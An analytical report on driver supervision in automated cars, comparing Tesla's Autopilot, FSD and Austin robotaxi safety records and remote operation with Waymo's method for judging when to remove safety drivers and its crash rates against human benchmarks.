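In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States, to update their software. The update made warnings more prominent, added checks when a driver switched on automatic steering away from controlled-access highways, and suspended automatic steering for drivers who repeatedly ignored the warnings. When NHTSA closed its investigation four months later, it opened another into whether the recall had worked. It already knew of 20 crashes in updated cars and noted that owners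 had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse that part.

Tesla then loosened the checks. During 2024 it stopped asking FSD drivers to apply turning force to the steering wheel as long as the camera could see their eyes on the road. This was arguably an improvement, since the camera measures something closer to attention. In December 2025 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said that the newest version of FSD would let drivers text, depending on the surrounding traffic. This change is harder to defend, because most states ban texting at the wheel and because it leaves the software to judge when it needs supervision, even though the driver is there to catch the software's misjudgements and remains responsible for them.

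NHTSA has since opened two investigations into FSD itself. The first began in October 2024, after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, including one that killed a pedestrian. In March 2026 the agency moved it to an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million cars, the stage that can lead to a recall. The second began in October 2025 and concerns cars that ran red lights or drove into the wrong lane with FSD on.

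Reported crashes have meanwhile risen. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) counted 236 crashes with Tesla's driver assistance in July 2026, four of them fatal, which was more crashes than in any earlier month. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) added three deadly crashes from federal records, though redactions limit what the public can learn about these crashes. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of the company, counted 950 crashes in which airbags deployed between January and September 2026, about 2.7 times as many as a year earlier.

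These counts alone do not show that the software or its supervisors got worse, because more owners use FSD and they use it in harder places. City driving rose from 36% to 42% of FSD miles in eleven months. However, Motorhead argues that crashes grew faster than miles.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami divided the blame for an Autopilot crash between Tesla and the car's owner. George McGee was driving his Tesla on Autopilot near Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019 when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. His foot was on the accelerator, which overrides Autopilot's speed control. The car ran through a T-junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. The jury found Tesla one third responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million, $200 million of it punitive. Tesla argued that McGee alone was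 at fault and said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

McGee, like Vasquez, had looked away from the road because of a phone. Arizona prosecuted only the person in the driver's seat. The Florida jury assigned most of the responsibility to McGee, but it also held Tesla liable for designing and selling a system that allowed such a lapse.

### Removing the monitors in Austin

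Tesla opened its Austin taxi service with about a dozen cars and a human safety monitor in each, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). The monitor usually sat in the front passenger seat and could stop the car, but had no steering wheel or pedals. This was already weaker supervision than an Uber operator could give, because avoiding some collisions requires steering.

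Musk repeatedly promised in autumn 2025 that Tesla would remove the monitors by the end of the year. Tesla met the deadline only for test rides by employees. The first public rides without a monitor came on 22 January 2026. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's self-driving work, said at the time that a few unsupervised cars would join a fleet that otherwise kept its monitors, and that "the ratio will increase over time" (Electrek, *Tesla starts Robotaxi rides without safety monitor in Austin*). He gave no crash rate or other threshold for raising the ratio.

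Videos then showed black Teslas with safety monitors inside driving closely behind the unsupervised cars. Electrek concluded that Tesla had only moved the monitors to a different vehicle. A monitor in a following car is less able to prevent a collision, because they see less and have less chance of acting in time. They can still reach the unsupervised car within seconds if it gets stuck or hits something.

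Accounts of how many cars ran unsupervised, and from when, seem to conflict. Tesla says unsupervised operation began in January. Jalopnik's *Tesla's 'Fleet' Of Unsupervised Robotaxis In Texas Appears To Have Been Cut*, apparently from the spring, found that the number of unsupervised cars had peaked at eight and that only four of those had appeared in the previous 30 days, out of 37 Tesla taxis in Austin. It relied on Robotaxi Tracker, a website run by Ethan McKanna, a Texas engineering student. In June, iTech Post's *Tesla Launches Larger Unsupervised Robotaxi Service in Austin as Autonomous Vehicles Grow* (2026) reported a wider service. In August, Bonk's *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (2026) reported that the whole Austin fleet seemed to be running without monitors. IT之家's *数据显示，特斯拉Robotaxi在奥斯汀或已实现完全无监督运行* (2026) reported that McKanna drew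 that conclusion from two weeks of observations.

The accounts agree if the first car lost its monitor in January and the last one did in August. The tracker may have missed some cars in the spring, but probably not many, judging by the mileage. Compton (2026), in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*, reported that on 22 July Tesla put its unsupervised total at just over 380,000 miles. If each car drove 100 miles a day, four to eight cars would have covered only about 54,000 to 107,000 miles between late January and early June. The other 270,000 or more would then fall in the seven weeks after the June expansion, which would take about 60 cars at the same daily distance.

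| Date | Supervision | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | A monitor in every car, usually in the passenger seat | About a dozen cars in Austin |
| December 2025 | No monitor on some employee test rides | Tracker had found 32 cars, with fewer than 10 usually running at once |
| 22 January 2026 | First public rides without a monitor; staffed cars follow behind | "A few" cars |
| Spring 2026 | Most cars still have a monitor | At most 8 unsupervised cars seen, later 4, out of 37 |
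| June 2026 | Wider service without monitors | 380,000 unsupervised miles in total by 22 July |
| August 2026 | Apparently no monitors left in Austin | 1 million miles announced on 3 September |
| September 2026 | Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, enter service in Austin | Nearly 2 million miles by the end of the month |
| Mid-October 2026 | No monitor | 558,000 miles in one week, 438,000 of them in Austin |
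| December 2026 | No monitor; Cybercabs in Austin and Dallas, with Miami due on 10 December | 10 million "autonomous" miles claimed |

*Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) gives the figure for early September, and *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) gives the weekly ones. The last figure may not belong in the same series, because Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not establish whether Tesla had included supervised driving. At mid-October's weekly pace, the unsupervised cars would have reached only about 6.7 million miles by the date of that figure, so either the fleet kept growing quickly or the total includes other miles.

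Tesla therefore moved slowly at first and then sped up. For four and a half months it ran only a few unsupervised cars. From late July to mid-October the total unsupervised distance doubled about once a month, so each month exposed the public to roughly as much unsupervised driving as all the previous months combined.

### What fourteen crashes can show

By mid-January 2026, Tesla's Austin taxis had been in 14 crashes that the company had to report to NHTSA. They had driven an estimated 800,000 miles, which works out to one crash per 57,000 miles (Gioino, 2026, *By Tesla's own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse*). According to Tesla's own safety reports, the average American driver has one minor collision per 229,000 miles. The taxis crashed four times as often as that, and almost nine times as often as the rate Gioino attributes to NHTSA, one crash per 500,000 miles.

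Fourteen is a small number, so chance could have moved it a good deal. If crashes happen independently and at a steady rate, the count follows a Poisson distribution. The lowest expected number of crashes compatible with the result is the one that would produce 14 or more only 2.5% of the time, and the highest is the one that would produce 14 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. These limits are 7.65 and 23.49, so the 95% range is:

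800,000 / 23.49 ≈ 34,000 miles per crash, to 800,000 / 7.65 ≈ 105,000 miles per crash

Even the favourable end of the range is less than half of 229,000. Differences in what counts as a crash might explain the gap, but chance does not.

Companies must report even very minor contacts to NHTSA. Gioino describes the five most recent of the fourteen crashes. In one, a bus and a stationary Tesla collided. In two others, a Tesla backed into an object at 1 or 2 mph. The other two were collisions with a heavy truck at 4 mph and a fixed object at 17 mph. People who reverse into a pole at walking pace seldom tell the police, so benchmarks built on police reports miss most of these crashes. The 500,000-mile figure is close to the total miles Americans drive divided by the number of crashes police record. That calculation also understates how often a single car crashes, because many crashes involve two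 or more vehicles.

Waymo's record shows that the comparison can be misleading. Electrek puts Waymo at about one reported crash per 98,600 miles, which looks five times worse than the 500,000-mile benchmark, yet Waymo's cars have been in far fewer serious-injury crashes per mile than human drivers. Waymo's reported crash rate also falls just inside the range of plausible rates for Tesla, given Tesla's 14 crashes.

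A low-speed crash can still cause harm. Tesla first reported a July 2025 collision at 2 mph as property damage only, then later amended the report to say that someone had gone to hospital. At the time, Tesla also withheld all its crash descriptions as confidential business information, so outsiders could not tell who was at fault.

The distance is uncertain too. Gioino starts from about 700,000 paid miles by the end of November, while Electrek cites a Tesla disclosure of 250,000 miles by early November. If both figures cover the same cars, those cars drove 450,000 miles in about a month, or about 470 miles a day for each of the 32 cars the tracker had found. That is hard to believe when the fleet rarely had ten cars running at once. Tesla was also offering rides with a driver in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the larger figure may include some of those miles. If the Austin cars drove only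 400,000 miles, they crashed once every 29,000 miles.

All of these rates measure the software together with a monitor, because public rides without one began only after the period ended. If the monitors had prevented half of the crashes, there would have been 28 crashes without them. Tesla's records of when monitors stopped the cars would be better evidence than the crash count of whether Tesla could safely remove the monitors.

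### The record without monitors

In later federal files, Motorhead counted 19 crashes with a monitor on board, up from the original 14, and 24 without one. The unsupervised cars had driven nearly two million miles by the end of September 2026, so they had about one crash per 83,000 miles, with a 95% range of 56,000 to 130,000.

That range overlaps heavily with the one for the first 14 crashes, so there is no sign that removing the monitors made crashes more frequent. The monitors may still have been preventing some crashes, though. The software, streets and cities all changed between the two periods, and better software could have hidden the effect of removing the monitors, as in the invented example at the start.

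The unsupervised cars appear to have crashed about half as often per mile in August and September as they had before. By the end of July they had driven perhaps 450,000 miles and crashed nine times, or once per 50,000 miles. In the next two months they drove about 1.5 million miles and crashed 15 times, or once per 100,000 miles. With so few crashes the improvement could be chance, but the figures do not support the newsletter Motorhead's claim that the taxis' record got worse. Motorhead emphasises that crashes rose from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September, but the distance driven rose faster.

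Tesla prefers to measure safety by the harm its cars cause. In July Elluswamy told investors that the unsupervised cars had driven their 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents", although by Motorhead's count they had already been in at least six reported crashes. Tesla published its first robotaxi safety report in October. According to DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), an automatically generated news brief, the report covers 4.99 million kilometres (3.1 million miles) driven in seven cities by 18 October, with no injuries, no deployed airbags, and no pedestrians or cyclists hit. Tesla estimated from police data that human drivers would have had nine injury crashes over that distance.

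The distance fits the other sources. Nearly two million miles by the end of September, plus two and a half weeks at around half a million a week, comes to about 3.1 million. However, Motorhead lists an unsupervised crash that sent someone to hospital, which conflicts with the reported absence of injuries. Tesla may define an injury or a driverless mile differently.

One injury would not ruin Tesla's case. If human drivers would be expected to have nine such crashes, the probability of seeing one or none is e⁻⁹ × (1 + 9), or about 0.1%. But it matters more whether nine is the right number. The taxis ran only from 6 a.m. to midnight, avoiding the hours when drunk and exhausted drivers do much of their damage, and Tesla chose where they drove. A fair benchmark would cover human driving on the same streets at the same hours.

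Tesla's record is too short to show how its fleet's death rate compares with the national rate. There are roughly 1.25 deaths per 100 million miles driven on US roads, so by the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive about 240 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse. Tesla's fleet had driven little more than 1% of that distance by mid-October.

Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, reported eight Cybercab crashes in two months. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* adds that only four of them happened in driverless taxi service, all at about 5 mph or less. The two crashes that injured someone happened at higher speeds, during tests with a test driver.

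### Tesla's argument for a large fleet

Musk has long defended releasing unfinished automation to customers. In a 2016 company plan, he wrote that it was morally wrong to hold back partial automation that was already safer than a person driving unaided. He also wrote that regulators around the world would probably want to see something like six billion miles of driving. Millions of customers' cars can cover that distance, which no company could pay safety drivers to do, and they will meet rare events that a test fleet never sees. When an owner takes over, engineers also get a recording of a moment when the software may have been about to make a mistake.

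This addresses a weakness in Uber's Tempe testing, which repeated the same short loop. But takeovers reveal only the errors that owners notice. If owners text while driving and watch the road less, they will take over less often, and the software will seem to need less supervision.

Tesla's headline safety figures come from the same supervised driving. Gioino reports that for the third quarter of 2025, Tesla claimed one crash per 6.36 million miles with its driver assistance on, against one per 963,000 miles for Teslas driven without it. But owners use the system disproportionately on highways, where crashes are rarer per mile whoever is driving, and a person was ready to correct it. At most, the figure shows that an owner with the software is safer than an owner alone. The Austin taxis, which run a modified version of the same software, had a reported crash about every 57,000 miles even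 with a monitor. The two figures count different kinds of crash, so the hundredfold gap between them doesn't measure a difference in safety, but it does show that the first figure is a poor predictor of the second.

The stronger part of Tesla's case is how it began in Austin, with few cars, one city, staff following behind, and months of waiting before it expanded. Those were small steps that Tesla could easily have reversed. Musk still describes the expansion as cautious. According to 凤凰网科技's *马斯克坦言无人驾驶出租车难题* (2026), which relays a CNBC report, he said at the shareholders' meeting on 3 December 2026 that Tesla had to be sure its cars could handle an especially dangerous junction or a complicated railway crossing before entering a new area.

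### Employees who drive the car from elsewhere

Now that the monitors are gone, the people closest to supervising the taxis are Tesla employees at screens in Austin, Texas, and Palo Alto, California. Electrek interpreted a photograph of the control room, showing steering wheels in the background, as a sign of heavy remote monitoring. Tesla described the operation in a letter of 26 March 2026 to Senator Edward Markey, who had asked several companies about their remote staff. The same collection includes a trucking company's reply, Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026).

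According to Tesla's letter, staff respond when a car or passenger requests help, but do not watch the cars as they drive. Software assigns each request to an employee, who can talk to the passenger, change the destination or path, restart systems, or move the car a short way forwards or backwards. If everything else fails, an employee may drive the car. The employee can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and the car then limits its speed to 10 mph. Tesla says this is rare and avoids leaving a car in a bad position until someone comes to move it.

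The arrangement helps when a car has stopped, but not when it is driving into a danger it has not detected. The steering wheels in the photograph are therefore consistent with the letter, and the employees who use them do not replace the monitors.

Remote drivers also cause crashes. Motorhead found five reports in which an employee was driving a Tesla taxi remotely when it crashed, and puts Tesla at fault in all of them. Three happened after 22 January 2026. In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not continue before the employee took over. Tesla recorded its automated system as engaged in all five. In two, it did not mark a remote operator in the relevant field, so only the written description showed that an employee was driving. Motorhead found no such crash in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company.

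Five crashes is a small number, but nobody can say whether the rate is high without knowing how far employees drive remotely. Markey had asked how often remote staff step in, how long the connection takes and whether they had contributed to any crash. Tesla left those questions out of its published answers and wrote that some of the information requested would reveal trade secrets. By Motorhead's count, two of the five crashes had happened before Tesla replied. A delay in the video matters even at low speed. If the video reached the employee half a second late, a car moving at 10 mph would be more than two metres ahead of where it appeared to be.

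The Cybercab makes Tesla more dependent on these employees. A field worker or police officer can get into a stuck Model Y and drive it away, but a Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals. Musk told shareholders that Tesla's staff connect to a stuck Cybercab and drive it like a radio-controlled car, and that it would be dangerous to let everyone on the internet do this. Leaving out the controls also makes it harder to go back to having a monitor in the car. Tesla could still seat an employee in a Cybercab to stop it, but that employee could not steer the production car.

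Tesla now plans to sell the Cybercab to the public. Levin's *Tesla Will Sell 'A Few' Cybercabs This Month, Elon Musk Says* gives a price of $29,990, plus $299 a month for software that will work only in certain areas. But the software that would let owners free a stuck car themselves is unfinished, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026), and Musk expects to sell only a few cars before the end of December.

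## Waymo: why the driver was removed, and how the safety of doing so was judged

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States. It began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. Early on, its engineers tried a system close to what Tesla sells now, in which the car drives itself on the freeway while the person behind the wheel watches. They abandoned the idea after lending the cars to colleagues.

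### The argument that driving requires removal

In autumn 2012, Google employees from outside the project volunteered to use automated Lexus cars on the freeway part of their commute. They merged by hand, settled into a lane and then switched the system on. According to Waymo's *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015), Google told them that the technology was at an early stage, and they signed forms promising to pay attention all the time. Jalopnik's *Google's Waymo Asked People To Test Its Semi-Autonomous Car Tech* adds that Google watched them through cameras and threatened to take the car away from anyone who broke the rules.

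Some of the drivers texted anyway, and The Drive reported that some slept. John Krafcik, Waymo's chief executive when the story came out, said it was hard for these drivers to take over because they had "lost contextual awareness". X, the Alphabet laboratory that developed the project, concluded that nobody could reasonably expect people to pay attention for a whole ride and take back control at short notice.

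Google published no figures from the trial, and the executives who described it were defending a strategy. But the volunteers knew the software was unfinished, had promised to watch it and knew they were being filmed. If even they stopped watching, ordinary customers probably would too.

A driver who has stopped watching the road also needs time to take over. According to Strauss, in *Google Reveals Why It Made Its Cars Completely Driverless*, Google's testers took too long to regain enough attention for highway speeds. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, measured the delay in a driving simulator. They prompted 26 drivers travelling at 70 mph to resume control when ready, which took them about 2 to 26 seconds. The median was about 4.5 seconds for drivers who had been watching the road and about 6 seconds for those who had been reading.

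Hazards often leave less time than the simulator drivers took to respond. If a vehicle pulls out 30 metres ahead of a car doing 40 mph, the car reaches it in 1.7 seconds. In the Tempe crash, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds. The simulator drivers were under no time pressure, and people react faster in an emergency, though not always well. The delay is most damaging at Level 3, where the driver is allowed to stop watching. It matters at Level 2 only because people stop watching even though they are supposed to keep doing so.

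The third premise is that a taxi company can afford safety drivers during testing but not permanently. Uber employed more than six operators for each of its cars in Tempe. If a safety driver costs $30 an hour and a city taxi averages 15 mph, supervision costs $2 a mile. That is about as much as paying somebody to drive, and the company also has to pay for the automation.

Finally, some passengers cannot drive. Steve Mahan, who is legally blind, sat in the driver's seat of one of Google's cars in 2012 with a test driver beside him and a police escort. Waymo's *On the road with self-driving car user number one* (2016) describes his 2015 ride alone on public roads, which Waymo calls the world's first fully driverless ride. Partial automation would not help Mahan, because he could not supervise it. But a taxi with a paid safety driver would serve him well, so the fact that some passengers cannot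 drive rules out relying on them for supervision, but does not rule out having an employee supervise.

Together, the premises show that a car is a poor product if its passenger must supervise it and an expensive one if a paid supervisor must, but they do not show that the software can drive safely alone. If it cannot, the evidence about inattention is a reason to keep people driving.

### The case for keeping a human driver

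One alternative is to leave the person driving and have the automation intervene only to prevent a crash. Toyota's research arm has worked on such a design, called Guardian. The person cannot stop paying attention as easily, because they have to drive the car themselves. Automatic emergency braking is the simplest example, and Waymo cites a reduction of about 50% in crashes where the equipped car runs into the one ahead. Another alternative is partial automation with strict monitoring, in which a camera tracks the driver's eyes and the car reacts within seconds when the driver looks away. Google's 2012 trial did not test that, because the threatened penalty for inattention was losing the car later.

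There is little evidence that partial automation supervised by a driver improves safety. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, reported little sign that partial automation was preventing crashes in Nissan and BMW cars. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS warns that the monotony of supervising such systems tires people's attention, and that many drivers trust them too much. The Autopilot crashes in which drivers had five seconds or more to react also suggest that people supervise these systems poorly, although Tesla's checks on driver attention were weak for most of that period.

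Even paid supervisors sometimes fail to monitor the car. In June 2018, three months after the Tempe crash, a Waymo safety driver travelling alone fell asleep after about an hour on the road. Quartz's *Waymo’s self-driving car crashed because its human driver fell asleep* reports that the driver accidentally touched the accelerator, which switched off the automation, and then did not respond to the warnings. The car hit the freeway median.

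Waymo has since proposed measures against fatigue. Axios' *Smart cars' biggest safety risk?* (2022) lists cameras, frequent breaks, training in recognising tiredness, and small tasks such as pressing a button on the steering wheel during long uneventful stretches. A company can require its employees to follow these measures, but customers who bought a car for comfort may not accept them.

Insurance claims allow a rough comparison between driverless cars and people driving modern cars with driver assistance. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo covering 25.3 million driverless miles. Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than all human-driven cars. Against only the newest human-driven cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%. The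 newest human-driven cars therefore had only about 15 to 20% fewer claims than human-driven cars overall.

That comparison is evidence against the rival view wherever Waymo operates, but it is not conclusive, because the newest cars had a mix of features, few of which were strictly monitored systems, and people who buy new cars differ from other drivers. Most American roads are also outside the conditions in which any driverless service operates. A human driver with good emergency braking is the safer choice on those roads, and also when a company's software has no record of driving alone.

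### Replaying the moments when a driver took over

Before it could remove its own safety drivers, Waymo had to estimate what they had been preventing. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, describe its method, counterfactual simulation, and apply it to 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with trained operators near Phoenix in 2019. The operating conditions were roads with speed limits up to 45 mph, at any hour, but not in heavy rain or dust storms. For each moment when an operator took over, Waymo went through these steps:

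1. It gave the self-driving software the car's position, speed and recorded sensor data from just before the takeover, and let the software drive on in simulation for a few seconds. It used the version that had been in the car that day, because engineers had since used these same events to improve the software.
2. It compared the simulated path with the recorded paths of everyone else nearby. If the car never occupied the same space as another road user, the event ended there.
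3. If the paths overlapped, Waymo replaced the other road user's recorded path with a modelled reaction.
4. If the two still touched, Waymo estimated the severity from the speed, the angle and what the car had hit.

The third step handles cases where the operator's action changed what other people did. In the paper's example, the car slows for a pedestrian near a crosswalk. The operator sees that the pedestrian is not going to cross, takes over and speeds up. In the simulation, the car keeps slowing and the recorded vehicle behind drives through it, because the real driver had no reason to brake. The model therefore simulates how the driver behind would react to the slowing car.

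Twenty-seven takeovers, less than 0.1% of the total, led to a simulated contact. The cars also had 20 actual contacts, making 47 in all. Schwall and colleagues count 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts, because the operator had made two of the actual collisions milder, and for those two they use the more severe simulated version. Eight of the 47 were severe enough to set off an airbag in at least one vehicle, and another road user had made an error in all eight. Waymo expected none of the 47 to cause severe or life-threatening injuries.

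These counts show what share of contacts the operators prevented, a figure Uber never had for its own operators. One contact happened in a car with nobody behind the wheel. Of the other 46, the operators prevented 27, or 59%. Counting only the 19 contacts that happened under supervision would have made the software look 2.4 times better than it was. The operators probably could not have prevented all 19, since in at least 13 of them another vehicle ran into the back of the Waymo.

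The estimate depends heavily on assumptions about how other road users would have behaved. Waymo's model gives each of them a single response to a given situation, with a fixed reaction time and limits on braking and swerving. Real drivers vary, and a distracted one may not brake at all. Waymo made an exception for a wrong-way driver at night, whom it assumed to be too impaired or tired to react. Waymo also applies the model only after the first comparison has found an overlap, so the model can remove a predicted collision but never add one. A driver who behaved well in the recording might have panicked and crashed if the Waymo had acted differently, and the method would miss that crash. Schwall and colleagues accept that some simulated collisions might not have happened and that some near misses might have become collisions.

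The risk of severe crashes was harder to judge, because none occurred in the 6.1 million supervised miles. By the rule of three, that record is compatible with a rate of up to 0.49 per million miles. Waymo's later benchmark for human drivers in Phoenix is about 0.10 crashes with a serious injury per million miles, so the supervised miles could not rule out a rate about five times the human one. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that the distance was too short for conclusions about severe crashes, and say that Waymo relied on scenarios staged in simulation and on closed tracks. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver. According to Waymo, the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Waymo built both the software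 and the simulation, and had only partial knowledge of what had happened in the real crashes.

Waymo then removed its drivers gradually. In early 2020 its Phoenix services gave 1,000 to 2,000 rides a week, and only 5 to 10% of them had no one behind the wheel. From the start of 2019 to the end of September 2020, the driverless cars covered 65,000 miles and had one collision, in which another car hit the Waymo from behind. The rate estimated from supervised driving implied about 0.5 collisions over that distance, so one collision was too few to test the estimate.

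### How Waymo approves a release

Waymo repeats the decision every time it wants to put new software into its driverless cars. Webb, Smith and colleagues (2020) published the first outline of the process, which combined simulation, closed-course tests and driving on public roads. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) sets out the company's safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account and lists twelve criteria.

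| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from breakdowns, design gaps and foreseeable misuse, and whether engineers have reduced each to its target |
| Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could get in and how much harm could follow |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system passes the tests attached to each written requirement |
| Collision avoidance testing | Performance in conflicts that other road users start, against a reference driver |
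| Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles, by severity, against a human benchmark |
| Impeded progress | How often and how long cars stop wrongly, delay others or need retrieving |
| Rules of the road | How often the cars break traffic law |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour close to pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity | Performance in situations likely to cause bad injuries, and how often new ones turn up |
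| Conservative severity estimates | Known software bugs, judged by their worst plausible result |
| Risk management | Risks still above "very low", and whether staff resolve them on time |
| Field safety | Problems with cars already in service, including whether to suspend them |

The collision tests compare Waymo's system with a model of a driver who is never impaired and always has their eyes on the hazard, which is a higher standard than an average person would set. The predicted collision rate combines real crashes with simulated ones from the method described above, so each new approval still depends partly on the record of supervised driving.

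Three groups of employees review each new release. A specialist responsible for each method reports on it, a committee of senior staff makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides. The board approves the targets before each round of evaluation, which makes it harder to lower them after a disappointing result. It also decides how to phase in the release: in which weather and on which roads, how quickly across the fleet, and with what maximum mileage in each city. The mileage cap limits the harm if the prediction is wrong.

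Favarò and colleagues publish no numerical targets, arguing that the industry and regulators must first agree on what to measure. The board weighs the twelve results by judgment, with no formula and no criterion that automatically blocks a release, although single events have stopped some deployments. A separate team writes the safety case and another reviewer checks it for bias, but all of them work for Waymo. Outsiders can therefore learn what kinds of evidence the company collects, but not whether a release passed comfortably or only because the board accepted a bad result. Waymo (2025) says the industry has no consensus on how to make this decision, which is a reason for regulators to ask for the numbers.

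### Crash rates after removal

Once Waymo's cars drive without a supervisor inside, their safety record shows how the software performs without one. Victor, Kusano and colleagues studied the first million miles driven this way. Nobody reported an injury, and only two of the 20 contacts were comparable to the collisions in a national crash database. That database covers crashes serious enough for a police report and a tow truck.

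Two later peer-reviewed studies by Waymo's researchers compared its cars with human drivers. As *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises them, Kusano and colleagues (2024) found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-recorded crashes over 7.1 million miles. In 2025 they extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and eleven crash types, and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

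IIHS then made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), starting with 1,692 federal reports of crashes from mid-2021 to the end of 2024 that involved automated cars from several companies. The researchers merged duplicates and kept only crashes on public roads with the automation engaged, which left 736. They judged that a reasonable person driving an ordinary car would or might have called the police after 159 of these. Driverless Waymo cars had 64 of those 159 crashes, in about 50 million miles.

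Waymo's newest figures run to June 2026 and cover 271.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) reported them in September.

| Source | Driverless miles | Type of crash | Fewer than human drivers | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million | Likely to reach the police | 68% | 60–75% |
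| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million | With injury | 81% | 68–89% |
| Waymo | 271.3 million | With injury | 82% | 79–85% |
| Waymo | 271.3 million | With an airbag deployed in any vehicle | 82% | 77–85% |
| Waymo | 271.3 million | With serious injury or death | 95% | 85–99% |

The ranges in the last three rows are calculated from the number of Waymo crashes, using the same Poisson method as for Tesla's taxis, and treat the human rate as exact. Waymo had only three serious crashes, compared with 58 expected at the human benchmark rate, and that gap is far too large to be due to chance.

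To build that benchmark, Waymo took police crash records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways. It counted crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because many crashes involve more than one vehicle. It then gave more weight to the neighbourhoods where its taxis drive most, because crowded streets have more crashes per mile. By a federal estimate, 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo also divided the police figure for injury crashes by 0.68.

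All these studies compare driverless Waymos with human drivers. A company deciding whether to remove a safety driver needs to compare its car's safety with and without one. Nobody outside Waymo can do that, because Waymo does not publish how many miles its cars have driven under supervision. Teoh and colleagues counted 25 supervised Waymo crashes likely to be reported to the police, but a crash rate can't be calculated without those miles.

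The crash figures allow a rough estimate of whether safety drivers would now be worth their cost. At the assumed $2 a mile, safety drivers for 271.3 million miles would have cost about $540 million. The cars had about 183 injury crashes over that distance. In 88 of them one vehicle rear-ended another. Judging by the IIHS data, the Waymo was usually the one hit, which a safety driver can seldom prevent. If safety drivers had prevented all of the other 95, the cost would have been about $5.7 million per crash prevented. The US Department of Transportation values saving a life at roughly $14 million, and only three of the 183 crashes caused a serious injury or death, so supervising every mile would now be poor value. But Waymo could not have made this calculation in 2020, because it learned these crash rates by removing the drivers.

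### Objections to the comparison

The average human driver may be too low a standard for judging Waymo's safety. The benchmark includes people who are drunk, exhausted or on their phones, and Streetsblog USA (2026) called it way too low. Teoh and colleagues agree that beating it does not make a car "safe". Waymo replies that it is measuring the effect of its service on the roads as they are, and that nobody can calculate a crash rate per mile for sober, attentive people because nobody knows how many miles they drive. That is a fair answer for a city deciding whether to welcome the taxis, but less satisfying for a passenger choosing between a Waymo and a careful professional driver. Waymo says that no public data exist for a comparison with taxis or ride-hailing.

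The effect of the choice of benchmark is clearest in San Francisco, where Waymo estimates the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and Teoh and colleagues estimate it at 1.27. In Phoenix the estimates are 1.95 and 1.33, and the correction for unreported crashes explains the difference almost exactly. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is still about three and a half times higher after accounting for that correction. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from geography, because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including suburbs, whereas Waymo gave more weight to the crowded streets where its taxis operate. Waymo's choice is the better match in principle, but the result depends on how well the weighting works.

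Even under the combination of assumptions least favourable to Waymo, its injury crash rate is 55% below the human rate. Waymo's own figures, which include every alleged injury, show 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. The IIHS human rate, with no correction for unreported crashes, is 1.49. The size of Waymo's advantage is therefore uncertain, but the advantage exists with or without the disputed adjustments.

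Under-reporting affects Waymo's other measures less. The company does not correct the human benchmark for unreported crashes that deploy airbags or cause serious injuries, so if some go unreported, the true human rate is higher and Waymo's advantage is greater. The benchmark also does not adjust for time of day, because mileage data come as yearly averages. In the IIHS sample, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. Waymo may drive more at night, when crash rates are higher, and if so, the benchmark is too low for a fair comparison.

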